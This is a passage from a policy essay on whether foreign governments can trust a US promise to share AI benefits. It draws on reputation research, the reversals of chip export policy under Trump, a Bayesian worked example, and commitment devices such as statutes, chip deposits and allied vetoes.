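In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied records of leaders' private discussions, covering German views of Britain and France in 1938–39, the Berlin crises of 1958–61 and the Cuban missile crisis. He found that leaders judged a threat by the other side's power and interests at the time and paid little attention to its past behaviour. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev kept setting deadlines over Berlin and letting them pass, yet Western leaders took his threats more seriously as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew.

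Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered Mercer and Press in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because a country with a strong reputation faces fewer challenges. Using statistics on military disputes between states, they found that countries that had backed down were substantially more likely to face new challenges. Weakness could explain both the backing down and the new challenges, and this is hard to rule out completely, but the evidence covers far more cases than Mercer's or Press's.

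Both sides of this dispute give other countries reason to doubt a promise to share AI benefits later. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, the chip record makes those countries trust Washington somewhat less. Under Press's theory, they would ignore that record and consider what the leading country can do and what it stands to gain. That gives them even more reason for doubt, because a country with a secure lead could keep nearly all the benefits.

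Leaders sometimes keep their word because voters or foreign governments would punish them for breaking it, and a 2025 survey experiment cited by Patell and Guest found that the risk of such punishment can make assurances credible. But Patell and Guest question whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments can punish a country only if it still needs them.

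### Is it the president's reputation or the country's?

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 256 House seats and 55 in the Senate, according to The Business Times' *Trump, weakened by midterms, needs a win when he meets Xi* (2026). From January 2027 Trump will share power with people who had no part in his chip deals.

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth tested whether people attach reputations to countries or to their leaders. They ran two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and the other about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. They varied how a country had behaved before and whether the same leader was still in charge, then asked respondents how firmly the country would stand this time. Respondents' expectations depended strongly on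 the country's record and moderately on the leader's. The leader's record mattered more when respondents read that the leader had more influence over policy.

An American president has great influence over chip exports, so much of this record probably reflects Trump in particular. Beijing seems to agree, but the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions inside his administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to him. Trump has encouraged this, since the assurance that Ng quoted from Shenzhen applies only while he and Xi are both in charge.

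That kind of trust does little to secure a promise that a later president would have to keep. The Business Times noted that a successor could be tougher, and that Chinese officials know it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has described a growing consensus in Congress for further limiting China's access to chips, according to *Spy scandal and midterm defeat heat up Trump's Asia visit* (2026). So a change of party is unlikely to make Washington more generous to China.

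Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times (*US midterms*, 2026) that the new Congress could restrain some of Trump's more disruptive plans but could also make it harder for him to carry out what he had agreed to. Sun said Beijing wants a counterpart capable of "delivering on commitments". He expects Beijing to ask for clearer schedules and to judge new promises by whether Trump can keep them.

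The country's reputation also suffers regardless of who is in office, because foreign governments have now learned how much American law lets one president do alone. They may not hold Trump's decisions against the next president, but still remember that the next president could make similar ones.

### How far should a reversal change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a rough answer. Suppose a foreign government starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the United States is reliable. Even a reliable country sometimes changes its policy, so say that a reversal has a probability of 0.4 if the United States is reliable and 0.8 if it isn't. After one reversal, the chance that it is reliable falls to

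(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 33%

Because 0.4 is half of 0.8, each independent reversal halves the odds. They start at 1 to 1, fall to 1 to 2 after one reversal, and reach 1 to 32 after five, a probability of about 3%.

Reversals with a common cause are much weaker evidence that the United States is unreliable. If a single decision, such as treating chips as part of the trade dispute, led to all five, the last four add almost no information beyond the first, because they would have followed from that decision whether or not the country is reliable in general.

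A period without a reversal is also evidence. It has a probability of 0.6 if the United States is reliable and 0.2 if it is not, so observing one triples the odds that the United States is reliable.

| What the foreign government sees | Belief that the United States is reliable |
|---|---|
| One reversal | 33% |
| Two independent reversals | 20% |
| Five independent reversals | 3% |
| Five reversals with one common cause | About 33% |
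| One reversal and one period without any | 60% |

The five changes were not independent, because Trump was responsible for all of them and the August 2025 licences partly undid the April requirement. But the remote access rule came 19 months after the H20 requirement, from different departments and for a different purpose. Counting these two withdrawals of access as between one and two pieces of evidence gives a belief between 20% and 33%, before any credit for the H200 policy, which stayed in place.

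These results depend heavily on the invented probabilities. If chip technology moves so fast that even a reliable government has a 70% chance of reversing itself, five independent reversals lower the belief that the government is reliable only to 34%.

The table also concerns reliability over chips. Suppose there is a 30% chance that whatever makes Washington reliable or unreliable over chips would also govern how it shared AI's benefits, and that otherwise the chip record is irrelevant. After one reversal, the belief that it would share as promised is

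0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 45%

Even five independent reversals would lower the estimate only to about 36%. Someone who thinks the two cases are closely linked should use a figure much larger than 30%, and most of the disagreement about the chip record is about how large that figure should be.

### Selling chips and sharing benefits

A government can restrict what it sells to other countries and still give to them generously. The United States, for example, has long kept military technology from countries it gave aid to.

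Foreign aid is arguably better evidence than the H20. In 2003 President George W. Bush started a programme to treat HIV abroad, which continued under four presidents and cost more than $100 billion. In January 2025 Trump paused foreign development aid, and by July his government had closed the agency that delivered most of it. The HIV programme survived in a reduced form. Poor countries had received this life-saving help for two decades but had nothing comparable to offer in return, and one president was able to disrupt it within weeks.

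Another objection is that America's conduct during a close race is weak evidence of what it would do with a secure lead, when it would fear China less and could afford to give much more. Today 1% of American output is roughly $300 billion a year, which no Congress would give away. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same sum would be 0.1% of it. Patell and Guest think the leader might prefer being a "beacon of prosperity" to being a hated hegemon, although they doubt this alone would restrain it. O'Keefe argues that sharing would also serve American security by giving poorer countries an alternative to China's development offers.

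But a secure leader would also need other countries less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that international cooperation on AI may be unnecessary if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserve the American lead, at least in the short term. The GovAI report notes that Washington might support benefit-sharing to advance its own economic and security interests. If so, the sharing would last only as long as it served those interests. This objection is a good reason to give the chip record less weight, but it doesn't make the promise more credible.

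In 2025 and 2026, Washington relaxed the H20 ban, opened H200 sales and approved large chip shipments to the Gulf. Defenders of the sales could also find this flexibility encouraging, because Washington was evidently willing to give others access when they offered something in return. Nvidia had revenue to share, the Emiratis had capital, and China has its minerals. But a country with a secure lead in AI might soon have better substitutes for all three, and a government that gives access only in exchange for something would then have no reason to continue.

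### Making the promise harder to break

Patell and Guest study ways for the United States to bind itself not to destroy its rivals, and part of their model also applies to promises to share AI benefits. If the leader breaks its promise, it gains V but suffers a penalty m, for a net gain of V − m. Keeping the promise is worth 0, so the leader keeps it when m is at least as large as V.

Money spent up front does not have this effect. If the leader has already paid m, it gets V − m if it cheats and −m if it is honest, so cheating is still better by V. A leader that planned to cheat would also pay, to keep everyone calm until it was strong enough to do so.

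In the chip deals, Nvidia or the countries that wanted access made the payments. Washington put up almost nothing that it would lose by cutting them off, apart from some tariff revenue.

| Device | Did the chip deals have it? |
|---|---|
| Delivery in advance | Partly. Delivered chips keep working, but Washington can restrict who uses them |
| Statute or treaty | No |
| Shared control of facilities | Not for China. In the UAE, many chips are to sit on Emirati soil, mostly under American operators |
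| Allied vetoes | No |
| Automatic penalties | No |

The simplest device is to deliver benefits in advance, because recipients don't have to trust the leader for what they already have. Early delivery also leaves them better able to build their own AI if the sharing stops. But O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep its chips and models, and he wants benefits that are robust to such a defection. Protecting the leader this way weakens the promise, because a leader that can withdraw benefits from a partner that cheats can also withdraw them from an honest one. Most of the benefits that *Sharing the AI Windfall* offers can be withdrawn, including monitored access to models.

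Giving foreign governments shares in AI companies might be a reasonable compromise. The governments would get richer as the companies did, without receiving dangerous technology or needing a new decision from Washington each year. Congress could still freeze the dividends or tax them heavily, but American courts protect shareholders far better than they protect a foreign buyer who relies on someone else's export licence.

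A statute would at least make the president ask Congress before stopping the benefits. Patell and Guest similarly suggest giving Congress a stronger role in decisions to use military force, which would make it politically harder to attack a rival. A statute would not have helped India, whose fuel supply ended because of an act of Congress.

Patell and Guest suggest a form of shared control in which many American AI chips are kept in a country over which Washington has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Unlike with an ordinary deposit, nobody would have to decide when to give the chips back, because the United States would always have some there.

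The American-run data centres planned in the UAE unintentionally look a little like such a deposit. But the UAE relies on the United States for its defence, has no agreed right to seize the chips, and would face American developers with far more computing power at home. A deposit would have to grow with the American economy for its loss to remain serious. A sufficiently powerful leader might also take the chips back by force, though Patell and Guest point out that the host could try to destroy them first.

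Allied vetoes have a Cold War precedent in COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to communist countries. O'Keefe proposes a modern version, with procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of its strongest members. COCOM required unanimity, so any member could block an exception for a sensitive sale. Countries promised AI benefits would instead need a say over any decision to stop deliveries.

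For now, allies have leverage to enforce a promise to share AI benefits. O'Keefe notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to advanced chips, and that Taiwan produces about 90% of those chips. Allies could agree to restrict these supplies automatically if the United States missed a delivery of the promised benefits. Patell and Guest cite a similar mechanism in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the sanctions came back. The allies' leverage would weaken if AI helped the United States make the machines and chips at home.

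Patell and Guest observe that rivals may expect to catch up, in which case these devices need to work only until they do. A promise to deliver set amounts each quarter for five years would be less inspiring than Amodei's, but other governments would know by the first missed delivery whether to keep believing it.
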